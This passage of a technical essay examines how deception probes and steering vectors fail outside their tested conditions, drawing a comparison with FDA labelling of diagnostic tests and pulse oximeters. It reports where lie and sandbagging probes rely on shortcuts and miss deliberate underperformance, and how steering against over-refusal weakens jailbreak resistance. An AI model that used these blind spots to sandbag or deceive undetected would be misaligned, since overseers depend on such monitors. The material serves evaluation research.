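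They then described the training activations by their first 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each new test, they searched for a small set of these components that would help. A probe trained on the role-play data using only that set, about 15 components, reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play activations therefore contained a direction that transfers, but an ordinary probe used other directions that worked just as well in training.

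This search used labelled examples of the new behaviour, which users often lack. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the difference would matter outside role-play. A probe that used the 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one small model and one training dataset, and the method worked least well on the behaviour that differed most from the training data.

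### Shortcuts behind perfect scores

A probe often learns a shortcut, a feature that coincides with the label in the training data but isn't what the maker wanted to detect. In 2026, one researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it, and got an AUROC of 1.00. The prompts contained a tag that marked the user as being on the free tier. Deleting that tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The probe had relied on the tag, so its score was not evidence about the model's beliefs.

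A probe that relies on a shortcut can still do well on new topics. *Rift* (2026) reports training a lie probe on one subject (geography, science or history) and testing it on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 for every combination. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template, a possibility the paper itself raises.

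von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for shortcuts more systematically. They had models answer questions in the role of, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected correct answers from the same models in their normal role. On Llama 3.3 70B, Apollo's recipe separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.862.

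In that test, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the prompt contained a role. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

Many probes may measure whether the model is following instructions. In one test of this, a model was asked for 7 + 6 and told to put the answer in square brackets. The test compared correct answers in round brackets, which break the instruction, with wrong answers in square brackets, which follow it. Apollo's recipe scored 0.170 on such examples, so it usually rated the true answer as the lie. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception did worse than guessing on other tests.

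This may explain a false alarm that Natarajan and colleagues describe. The model was prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, which went against the role, and the probe with Apollo's prompts flagged the answer as deceptive.

### Text the model did not write

The source of the training answers also matters. Developers often train lie detectors on answers written by people or other models, because these are easier to collect with reliable labels. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested how a detector trained on such answers performs on the model's own answers.

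When other writers produced both the training and test answers, the detectors caught 90% of lies while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers, except in the smallest models. But when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the test answers itself, a detector set for high recall flagged more than half of the truthful ones. These answers were longer and sometimes failed to follow instructions, which may have made the detector less accurate.

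Conversely, in the 70-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on the model's own answers raised many false alarms on answers by other writers. A mismatch between the writers of the training and test answers seems to matter more than which kind of text is used for training, so makers should state on the label who wrote the training answers.

A change of dataset had a similar effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, a collection of situations that pressure a model to lie, and applied them to lies about information in the prompt. In Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of these lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

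AUROC can stay high when one model reads text that another has written. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes trained on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read records of Gemini agents. A probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, but with one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even at 1% per turn, 39% of harmless 50-turn runs would contain at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

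### A new form or too broad a name

The Gemini probes and the deception probes fail in different ways. Adding 900,000 tokens of code to a request to attack a network changes the form of the input but not the request, so the name "cyberattack" still fits. The probe's maker can train on longer texts, change how the probe combines its scores, or state a maximum length.

Sandbagging differs from Apollo's training examples in a more basic way. A model that sandbags deliberately fails a test, while the model in Apollo's examples recites a fact after being told to act deceptively. People call both "deception", but they are different behaviours, and longer or better-formatted examples of the second won't make the probe detect the first. The maker has to either train the probe on sandbagging or give it a narrower name.

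Cooney and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations for one behaviour. They fine-tuned models to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it when asked. They trained a new probe for each model with Apollo's recipe and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Across these models and others trained to hide something, the median was 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. On ordinary prompted lies, the same recipe had reached 0.85.

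A second test used a prompt alone to produce the denial, because fine-tuning might have hidden the signal. The probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, no better than chance. It failed on this kind of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it, so the mistake was calling the probe a "lie detector" when its recipe doesn't cover this behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about what the name should cover. von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a flat-earther character's claims, because they could mislead a user whatever the model's reasons. Natarajan and colleagues count flagging harmless role-play as a fault. Cooney and colleagues say that a model which sincerely adopts a character's belief isn't lying. The same flag could therefore be correct under one definition and a false positive under another, and a user can't compare published scores without knowing which definition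 each test used.

Probes with different names can also be similar. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies produced scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so running all six would give a user little more information than running one.

The claim on a probe's label should describe the contrast that the maker tested. For Apollo's recipe, the label could read "separates replies given under instructions to be deceptive from replies given under instructions to be honest". This wording is less attractive than "detects deception", but it would have warned users not to rely on the probe to detect sandbagging.

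### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

One response is to train on more varied data. If probes learn shortcuts because their training examples are too similar, a large enough mixture of data should leave the intended property as the only thing the examples share. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable design and diverse training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that practical deployment critically depends on diverse data that represent the intended use.

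Evidence supports adding training data that resemble the inputs a probe handles badly. Training on long texts cut the share of long attacks that the softmax probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on the model's own answers also raised few false alarms on such answers.

It also helps to add training examples in which a known shortcut fails. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements and included questions for which the prompt required a wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. The new probe scored 1.000 on the test with brackets, which is unsurprising because the training data was designed with that shortcut in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play test is stronger evidence, since its training data contained no role-play characters.

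Simply making the training data more varied has helped much less. Changing the subject of the training facts had almost no effect in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments. The probe trained on the largest training set von Klinski and colleagues examined, with 129,776 answers, did well in role-play, with an AUROC of 0.901. But it scored 0.032 on the test with brackets, the worst result of all.

Cooney and colleagues tested the idea most directly, by training probes for 31 models on the more varied prompts from Natarajan and colleagues instead of Apollo's. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B, so the same prompts can have opposite effects on probes for closely related models.

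A probe's maker can add examples to counter a shortcut only after finding it, and other shortcuts probably remain undiscovered. In Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' shortcut tests almost perfectly, then scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. Nobody knows what that probe was responding to. A user who knows where a probe will run can collect and label a few hundred examples from there, which the maker of a general-purpose probe usually can't do.

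## Steering vectors at other strengths, on other prompts and on other models

A steering vector changes the model's answers, whereas a dictionary or a probe used outside its operating envelope gives a wrong reading but leaves the answers unchanged. A steering vector's effect also depends on its coefficient, a condition the other artifacts lack. The same vector can do nothing at a small coefficient and ruin the text at a large one.

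### From paired examples to a push

The usual steering vector, a difference of averages, comes from paired texts. For honesty, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, give the question "Is the sky often blue?", followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". If a(x, y) is the activation at answer y to question x, the vector from N pairs is

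v = (1/N)·Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Subtraction removes anything the two texts share, such as the subject of the question. Averaging over the pairs then cancels accidental differences, but only if they vary from pair to pair. For example, if the honest answer were always "Yes", the vector would mix honesty with the word "Yes".

The number of pairs also affects a vector's direction. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from random samples of 5 to 30 examples varied widely in direction. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

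The effect of the vector depends on how long the shift c·v is compared with the activation it changes. A shift of length 8 is 8% of an activation of length 100 but only 2% of one of length 400. If the shift is at right angles to the activation, it turns the shorter activation by 4.6 degrees and the longer one by 1.1 degrees. The angle matters because most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to each component, which preserves the direction and removes most of the difference in length. To turn the longer activation by the same angle as the shorter one, a user needs a coefficient four times as large.

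Activation lengths differ between models, layers and languages. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales its steering vectors to the average activation length at the chosen layer, measured on real chats. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calibrates steering strength separately for each language.

Many other developers publish only a coefficient, and these coefficients can't be compared with each other. For Braun and colleagues, a coefficient of 1 means adding the average difference without rescaling it. Others first rescale the vector to length 1. The number of steered tokens also varies. Lu and colleagues add their vector at every token, while some researchers add theirs only at the last one.

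### Positive on average, wrong for many prompts

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts instead. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they measured

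m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, so m rises when the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly. For each prompt, m was computed at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and a straight line was fitted to the results. If the line falls, steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt.

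In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. An average can hide this. If steering raises m by 2 on seven of ten prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other three, the average effect is still +1.1.

Braun and colleagues repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B, mostly at a coefficient of 1. They made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, and all seven had a positive average effect. Steering still shifted the model's output in the wrong direction on about a third of all test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

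These shares count any fall in m, however small. If m drops from 3.0 to 2.9, the model still picks the same answer. Similarly, a rise in the average doesn't show that any answer changed. A maker who wants to tell users what they will see should also report how many answers flipped in each direction.

Part of the unreliability comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training pairs so that "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often. The models were still easier to steer towards the behaviour when it was labelled with one letter rather than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a vector free of this bias.

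### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict how well a vector will work. The vector's maker can compute both before steering anything, using activations recorded for the pairs.

The first is agreement among the training differences. Each pair gives a difference, and the maker measures its cosine similarity to the finished vector. In datasets where steering worked well, most differences pointed roughly the same way as the vector. In the worst datasets they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Averaging scattered differences still produces a vector, but one that represents few of them.

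The second is separation. The maker projects all activations onto the line between the average positive activation and the average negative one, then compares the gap between the averages with the spread around them:

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Suppose the averages are at +1 and −1 and both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. If σ is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% does. Steering moves an activation along this line, so if the two groups barely differ along it, steering is unlikely to turn an activation from one group into one from the other.

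In a longer account of this work, Braun attributes the failures to the method's simplicity. A steering vector applies the same shift to every prompt, and some behaviours may not correspond to any single direction. Both predictors come from one 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions, so they are better grounds for distrusting a vector than for trusting one.

### When the prompt changes

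Users rarely steer a model on the bare questions that the vector's maker used. Tan and colleagues simulated this difference by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour, either in the system message or before the question. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly worked on the changed ones too. The rank correlation between a vector's effects on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect was weaker on average on the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

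The vectors transferred better between the two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The correlation was weak but unwelcome, because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't show by itself.

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets for Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. If a published test shows that a behaviour is hard to steer in one model, it will probably be hard to steer in another.

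### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

A vector can have its intended effect and also change something else. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to reduce this over-refusal. They then measured general ability, safety on openly harmful requests, and safety when a jailbreak text came before such requests.

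The paper tests five methods. The table shows the scores before and after steering with a vector computed as a difference of averages. The vector's training examples included refusals of harmful requests, to keep it from weakening such refusals.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | General knowledge | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
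| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

All four models became clearly less safe when tested with jailbreaks, but tests without jailbreaks would have shown little or no loss of safety on three of them. One of the other methods removes everything the steering direction shares with genuine refusal, yet scores on the jailbreak test still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

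None of the general-knowledge changes in the table was statistically significant. The seven-point drop for the larger Llama model is still worth retesting with more questions, because Goyal and Daumé used only 500.

The likely cause is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's activations as well as in its wording. When Goyal and Daumé plotted activations along their two main directions of variation, jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that promotes compliance in that region therefore promotes it for both harmless and jailbroken requests.

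Their method of choosing the coefficient didn't guard against this, because it didn't take jailbreaks into account. They tried five values from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They report results only for that value, so a user can't tell whether a smaller coefficient would have preserved more of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The study covers one use of steering on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and other vectors may have other side effects or none.

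### Taking a method to other models

The published coefficient, layer and success rate usually come from one or two models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on many more, up to 36 models from 14 families. None of the three uses the difference of averages described above:

- DoLa adds no vector at all. It compares the model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen.
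- A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which are subunits of the attention component. The maker records them on prompts that contain solved examples of a task, and the user adds the sum to the residual stream.
- A *task vector* is a whole activation from a prompt with solved examples. It replaces the activation in a new prompt.

The team tested DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual, on ten models. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It also helped Pythia but did little for most of the other models, and Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44% to 39%.

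Function and task vectors are supposed to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples in the prompt. Da Silva and colleagues compared the steered accuracy with the accuracy the same model reaches when it sees five examples. The table gives the share of model-and-task combinations that reached at least half, or at least 90%, of that level:

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
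|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The search for the best settings varied the layer and the number of heads as well as the multiplier, which ranged from 0.5 to 64. The gain from 20% to 52% shows that the defaults don't suit most models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of strength. The 52% is also optimistic, because the team picked the best setting for each combination by its score on the test words. Some models didn't respond to steering at any layer.

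### Carrying a vector over with a fitted map

A user with a vector for one model can also try to translate it for another, much as others have done with probes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a map between the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The map consists of a matrix P and an offset b:

h·P + b ≈ h′

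Here h is an activation in the small model and h′ is the activation for the same token in the large model. They fitted a second map in the other direction at the same time and penalized the pair if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

A steering vector needs only P, because it is a difference between activations and the offset cancels:

(h₁·P + b) − (h₂·P + b) = (h₁ − h₂)·P

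Chen and colleagues tested vectors that make a model answer in another European language. They set each activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in that language, instead of adding a fixed amount. They transferred only a vector's direction between models. After moving the vector, they rescaled it to length 1 and set its strength by measuring the average again in the new model.

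The transferred vectors worked on average across languages, but the results for individual languages fell into two groups. Some vectors were about as good as the new model's own, and others were nearly useless. Vectors for more common languages tended to work better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

The method currently saves less work than it seems to, because a user must run text in the target language through the new model to measure the new strength. With some English text as well, they could make a new vector directly. Both models came from one family and shared a tokenizer, and the team fitted the map on ordinary web text without chat markers. The accurate entry for other pairs of models, or for a vector meant for chats, is therefore "never tested".

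### A floor instead of a fixed push

Another way to control the strength is to add only as much of the vector as an activation lacks. Lu and colleagues did this with the *Assistant Axis*, a direction they published for large open models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as itself. The axis is the average activation over the answers the model gave as itself minus the average over those in which it fully adopted a role.

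Ordinary steering along this axis has different effects at different strengths. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, the model said that Alibaba had built it. When they steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to come from São Paulo, and when they steered it further, it produced mystical prose. Someone who had tested only the weaker steering couldn't have predicted the mystical prose by extrapolating.

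Their alternative, *activation capping*, sets a minimum:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

The vector v has length 1, h·v is the component of the activation h along v, and τ is the minimum for that component. If τ is 10 and the component is 7, the formula adds 3v to the activation. If the component is 14, the formula changes nothing.

Lu and colleagues set τ from the distribution of components along the axis in a pool of 912,000 ordinary and role-played answers per model. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and kept the 25th, which best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving ability. Capping sets only a minimum, although they describe it as keeping activations within their typical range. That minimum is near the average for ordinary answers, so capping probably raises the component for many tokens in those answers too.

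The best setting capped eight layers at once in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80). It reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get them. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Because the setting was chosen on these same measurements, the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

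All of this was in English. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the English axis's similarity to those in other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

Yoo and colleagues then compared the published minimum with the model's ordinary answers in each language. The average English answer was above the minimum, but the average in all 30 other languages was below it, generally furthest below in the languages with the least text on the web. A cap meant to leave normal behaviour mostly alone would therefore steer the model during ordinary conversations in Swahili or Bengali. They didn't run the cap in these languages, so it isn't known whether this makes the answers better or worse.

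The English direction transferred to other languages better than the English minimum did. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a jailbreak that assigns the model an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave useful help with the harmful requests in 51% of cases. Steering strongly towards the Assistant end cut this to 23%, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When they steered the other way, the results for the two axes differed by only about two percentage points. Similarly, after model updates, a probe's ranking often still held but its threshold did not.

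Part of the difference between axes may be noise, because the team used machine translations that no native speaker checked and the model adopted roles less reliably in languages with little web text. But two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, too closely for noise to explain all of the difference from English.

### What a vector's name claims

People name a vector after its effect, and a file called "honesty" suggests that its maker found where the model represents honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of evidence about outputs can establish this. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately

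change ≈ c·J·v

where J is a matrix that describes how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a direction u that the later layers ignore, so that J·u = 0. Then

J·(v + u) = J·v + J·u = J·v

The vectors v and v + u have the same effect on the output. If u is at right angles to v and equally long, v and v + u are 45 degrees apart. Adding any multiple of u to v also gives the same effect, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour.

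The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it needs directions that the model ignores on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't show that they found any. They added random directions at right angles to v in two models and rated the resulting texts for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The ratings hardly changed, but adding such a direction moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering with v did. The models' outputs had therefore changed a lot in ways that the trait ratings didn't capture.

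In another test, two vectors for sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but produced similar ratings. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that the vectors are equivalent. The ratings could also be similar because neither vector changed them much.

Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of training prompt to derive steering vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors steered about equally well, even though some pairs had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. A steering test therefore can't establish which of two nearly perpendicular vectors, if either, is *the* direction for a behaviour.

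As with probes, a steering vector's name should describe what its maker measured, such as "makes Llama 2 7B more likely to choose the honest answer to two-choice questions, at layer 13 and coefficient 1". Vectors that have the same effect on the tested prompts may have different effects on others, so a user who swaps one for another has to test the replacement.

### The dose-response curve

A release should report results for a steering vector at several coefficients, just as pharmacologists test a drug at several doses, because a single coefficient can't show where the benefit or the harm begins. For each coefficient, it should give the effect on the target behaviour, the share of prompts on which the behaviour moved the wrong way, and the loss of general ability.

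Tan and colleagues tested seven coefficients, but they didn't measure general ability, and they summarized each curve by the slope of a straight line. A slope doesn't show whether steering starts to work less well above some strength.

The table shows what such a curve could look like for an invented vector of length 8, used where activations have a typical length of 100:

| Coefficient | Shift relative to activation | Answers showing the behaviour | Prompts moved the wrong way | Loss of general knowledge |
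|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 4% | 38% | 24% | 0 points |
| 1 | 8% | 52% | 18% | 1 point |
| 2 | 16% | 71% | 15% | 4 points |
| 4 | 32% | 64% | 31% | 19 points |

Suppose a user needs the behaviour in at least half of all answers, with at most 20% of prompts moving the wrong way and at most 2 points of lost knowledge. Of the tested coefficients, only 1 passes. At 2, the behaviour appears more often, but the loss of knowledge is too large. At 4, every measure is worse than at 2. A coefficient of 1.5 might pass, but the user would have to test it. Negative coefficients and those above 4 are outside the tested range.

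Someone using a different layer or a fine-tuned model can use the second column to choose a starting coefficient. If activations in their setup have a typical length of 400, a coefficient of 4 gives the same 8% shift. That coefficient still needs testing, because the rest of the row applies to the original model.

The maker should measure every row on the same set of prompts, separate from those used to pick the recommended coefficient. Each curve covers only one kind of prompt, so a vector meant for several languages needs a separate curve for each. If the behaviour is close to a safety property, as over-refusal is to refusal, the table also needs a column for that property measured under attack. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, that column would have shown the largest loss of safety in every model.

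## How medical devices and measuring instruments state their range

Makers of blood tests, thermometers and chemical toxicity models had to state tested ranges long before steering vectors were first published. Like steering vectors, these products give output under almost any conditions, and users can't tell from the output alone whether it is right. Regulators and standards bodies have set rules for what makers must document and who must do the testing when someone uses a product in a new way.

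### The label of a laboratory test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that test samples from the human body, such as blood or urine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2022) requires the leaflet that comes with such a product to give 15 items in one place and in a fixed order. The table shows the items that matter most for validity, with invented entries for a test of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

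| Required item | Entry for an invented troponin test |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Measures troponin in plasma, to help diagnose heart attacks in adults |
| Specimen conditions | Plasma from a heparin tube, stored at 2–8 °C for at most 24 hours |
| Known interfering substances | High doses of biotin lower the result |
| Range of calibration | 5 to 10,000 ng/L |
| Limitations, and when to test further | The result may still be normal soon after pain begins; repeat after three hours |
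| Expected values, and in whom | Below 20 ng/L in 99% of 600 healthy adults aged 20 to 75 |
| Performance | Agreement with an established method on 400 samples from patients with and without heart attacks |
| Date of last revision | March 2026 |

Every leaflet follows the same order, so a reader can see when an item is missing. Cards for interpretability artifacts follow no fixed order, so a user who can't find an item can't easily tell whether it was omitted or they overlooked it.

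Large doses of biotin, a vitamin people take for their hair and nails, can make some troponin tests read too low, so a doctor may miss a heart attack. The sample looks normal and the machine reports no error. The first token of a text can similarly distort a dictionary's output, and a maker who has noticed this could list it as a known interference.

The rule also requires a maker to identify the population in which it established the expected values, and to measure performance on samples from both "normal and abnormal populations". For a chemical reagent, the label must give the user a way to tell whether the product is still good. This can be an expiry date, a visible sign such as cloudiness, or a simple test the user can do.

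The maker of a probe could include a user test, such as ten short texts with their expected scores. With such a test, the team in the earlier example would have discovered within a minute that it was reading its malware probe from the wrong layer.

Products still in laboratory research don't need the full leaflet, but their labels must carry the sentence "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A product distributed for testing before commercial release carries a different warning: "The performance characteristics of this product have not been established." These warnings take little effort to write and make it clear to users that a result is missing. Most interpretability artifacts are research products too, and a maker with no time for a full label could still add one such line.

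### Who answers for use outside the label

A device's maker is responsible for its labelling. The FDA explains that US law defines labelling broadly, to include any written matter that accompanies the product. A device counts as misbranded if its labelling is misleading, lacks adequate warnings, or puts required information where an ordinary user is unlikely to read it. The FDA can then request a recall or take enforcement action.

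Federal law keeps the FDA from interfering when a doctor uses a legally sold device on a patient for a purpose that the label doesn't mention. The doctor is then responsible for that decision and may have to defend it in a malpractice suit.

A federal rule, 42 CFR part 493, requires a clinical laboratory to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range before it reports patients' results from an FDA-cleared test. The laboratory must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. The simplest tests, such as home pregnancy kits, are exempt. A laboratory that modifies a test must establish the accuracy, precision, sensitivity, interferences, range and normal values itself.

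A laboratory that runs a plasma test on saliva must therefore show that the test works on saliva, which would otherwise be the maker's responsibility. The rule allows the change, and the test may work. A team that applies a base model's dictionary to its own fine-tuned model is in much the same position, and under the laboratory rule it would have to test the dictionary on that model itself.

### Pulse oximeters and the people they were tested on

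A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip and estimates the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Makers can't derive this estimate from physics alone, so they fit a curve to readings from volunteers whose oxygen saturation a laboratory has measured in arterial blood. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a curve fitted to light-skinned volunteers may be wrong for people with darker skin.

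In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended that makers test an oximeter on at least ten healthy people and collect at least 200 pairs of readings. At least two of the volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, should have dark skin. The main measure is the root mean square error:

A = √(mean of (oximeter reading − arterial value)²)

For a finger clip, the typical limit was 3 percentage points over the whole group.

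A device can meet that limit and still work badly for some people. Suppose a maker takes 20 readings from each of eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers. In the light-skinned group, the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, so A is 2.0. In the dark-skinned group, the device reads 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so A is about 4.0. For all ten volunteers together, A = √(0.8·2² + 0.2·4²) ≈ 2.5, so the device passes.

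The 2013 guidance also asked for a plot of each volunteer's errors, so an attentive reviewer might have noticed the difference. But with only two people, nobody could tell whether it came from skin colour or from something else about those two people's fingers.

In 2020, researchers examined what happened in hospitals. They took pairs of measurements made within ten minutes of each other, one from an oximeter and one from arterial blood. They then looked at readings of 92–96%, which seem acceptable, and counted how often the arterial value was actually below 88%:

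| Patients | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 88 of 749 (11.7%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 160 of 939 (17.0%) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Yet at the Michigan hospital, their AUROC for detecting oxygen values below 88% differed by only 0.05, at 0.89 for White patients and 0.84 for Black patients. As with probes after a model update, AUROC gives little idea of how often the readings people act on mislead them.

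The study is limited because it used patients' self-reported race, an imperfect stand-in for skin colour, and because oxygen levels can change within ten minutes. Poor circulation also disturbs the readings, although adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulation barely changed them. In later research, patients whose low oxygen had gone unnoticed had more organ failure and died more often in hospital, though this doesn't prove that the false readings caused the deaths.

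A hospital could have followed the label exactly and still had this problem. The 2013 guidance recommended that makers name the patient population, the place on the body and conditions such as movement, but it did not call for accuracy by skin colour. The label therefore covered patients for whom the maker had almost no evidence, much as the name "deception detector" covers kinds of deception that the probe's maker never tested.

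### What the FDA proposes now

In 2021 the FDA warned the public that skin pigmentation, poor circulation, cold skin, tobacco and nail polish can all affect readings, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page. After two expert panels and a discussion paper, it proposed new tests in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance that would replace the one from 2013:

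| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Pairs of readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Skin colour | At least 2 people with dark skin, or 15% | At least 25% in each of three bands of a ten-step scale |
| Overall error of a finger clip | At most 3 points | Below 3 points, with statistical significance |
| Difference in average error between bands | No limit | Below 1.5 points above 85% saturation; below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

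The imaginary device with a 3-point gap would now fail at saturations above 85%, but it might still pass at lower ones, where the draft allows larger differences.

The draft also says that people whose data were used to fit the device's curve should not be in the group used to test it. The analysis should include every participant and every pair of readings, even invalid ones, and the maker should report how many were incomplete. By this standard, Alibaba could still exclude very large activations when training a dictionary, but if it excluded them from a test score, it would have to report how many.

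The FDA wants a pulse oximeter's label to give its accuracy for each third of the oxygen saturation range from 70% to 100%, its average error for each band of skin colour, the device settings used during the test, and the monitor models with which the maker validated the sensor. It also suggests a warning that "not all blood oxygenation values have been verified", with a reference to the values the maker tested. The device itself should show when its signal is too poor to trust.

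All of this is still a proposal. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) reports that the final version is a second-tier FDA priority for the coming fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. Even a final version would only recommend these tests, and makers could propose another approach that meets the law.

Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders* that companies and other interested parties have asked the FDA to justify the larger sample and to align its draft with an international standard then in development. The first request is somewhat reasonable, because a trial with 15 times as many volunteers costs far more. But the 2013 minimum was too small to measure the difference that the hospital data later revealed.

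Reporting has been slow to improve where it is not required. *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*, a news item from AONL, a US association of nurse leaders, cites a research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of information about participants' diversity in the public summaries of cleared devices.

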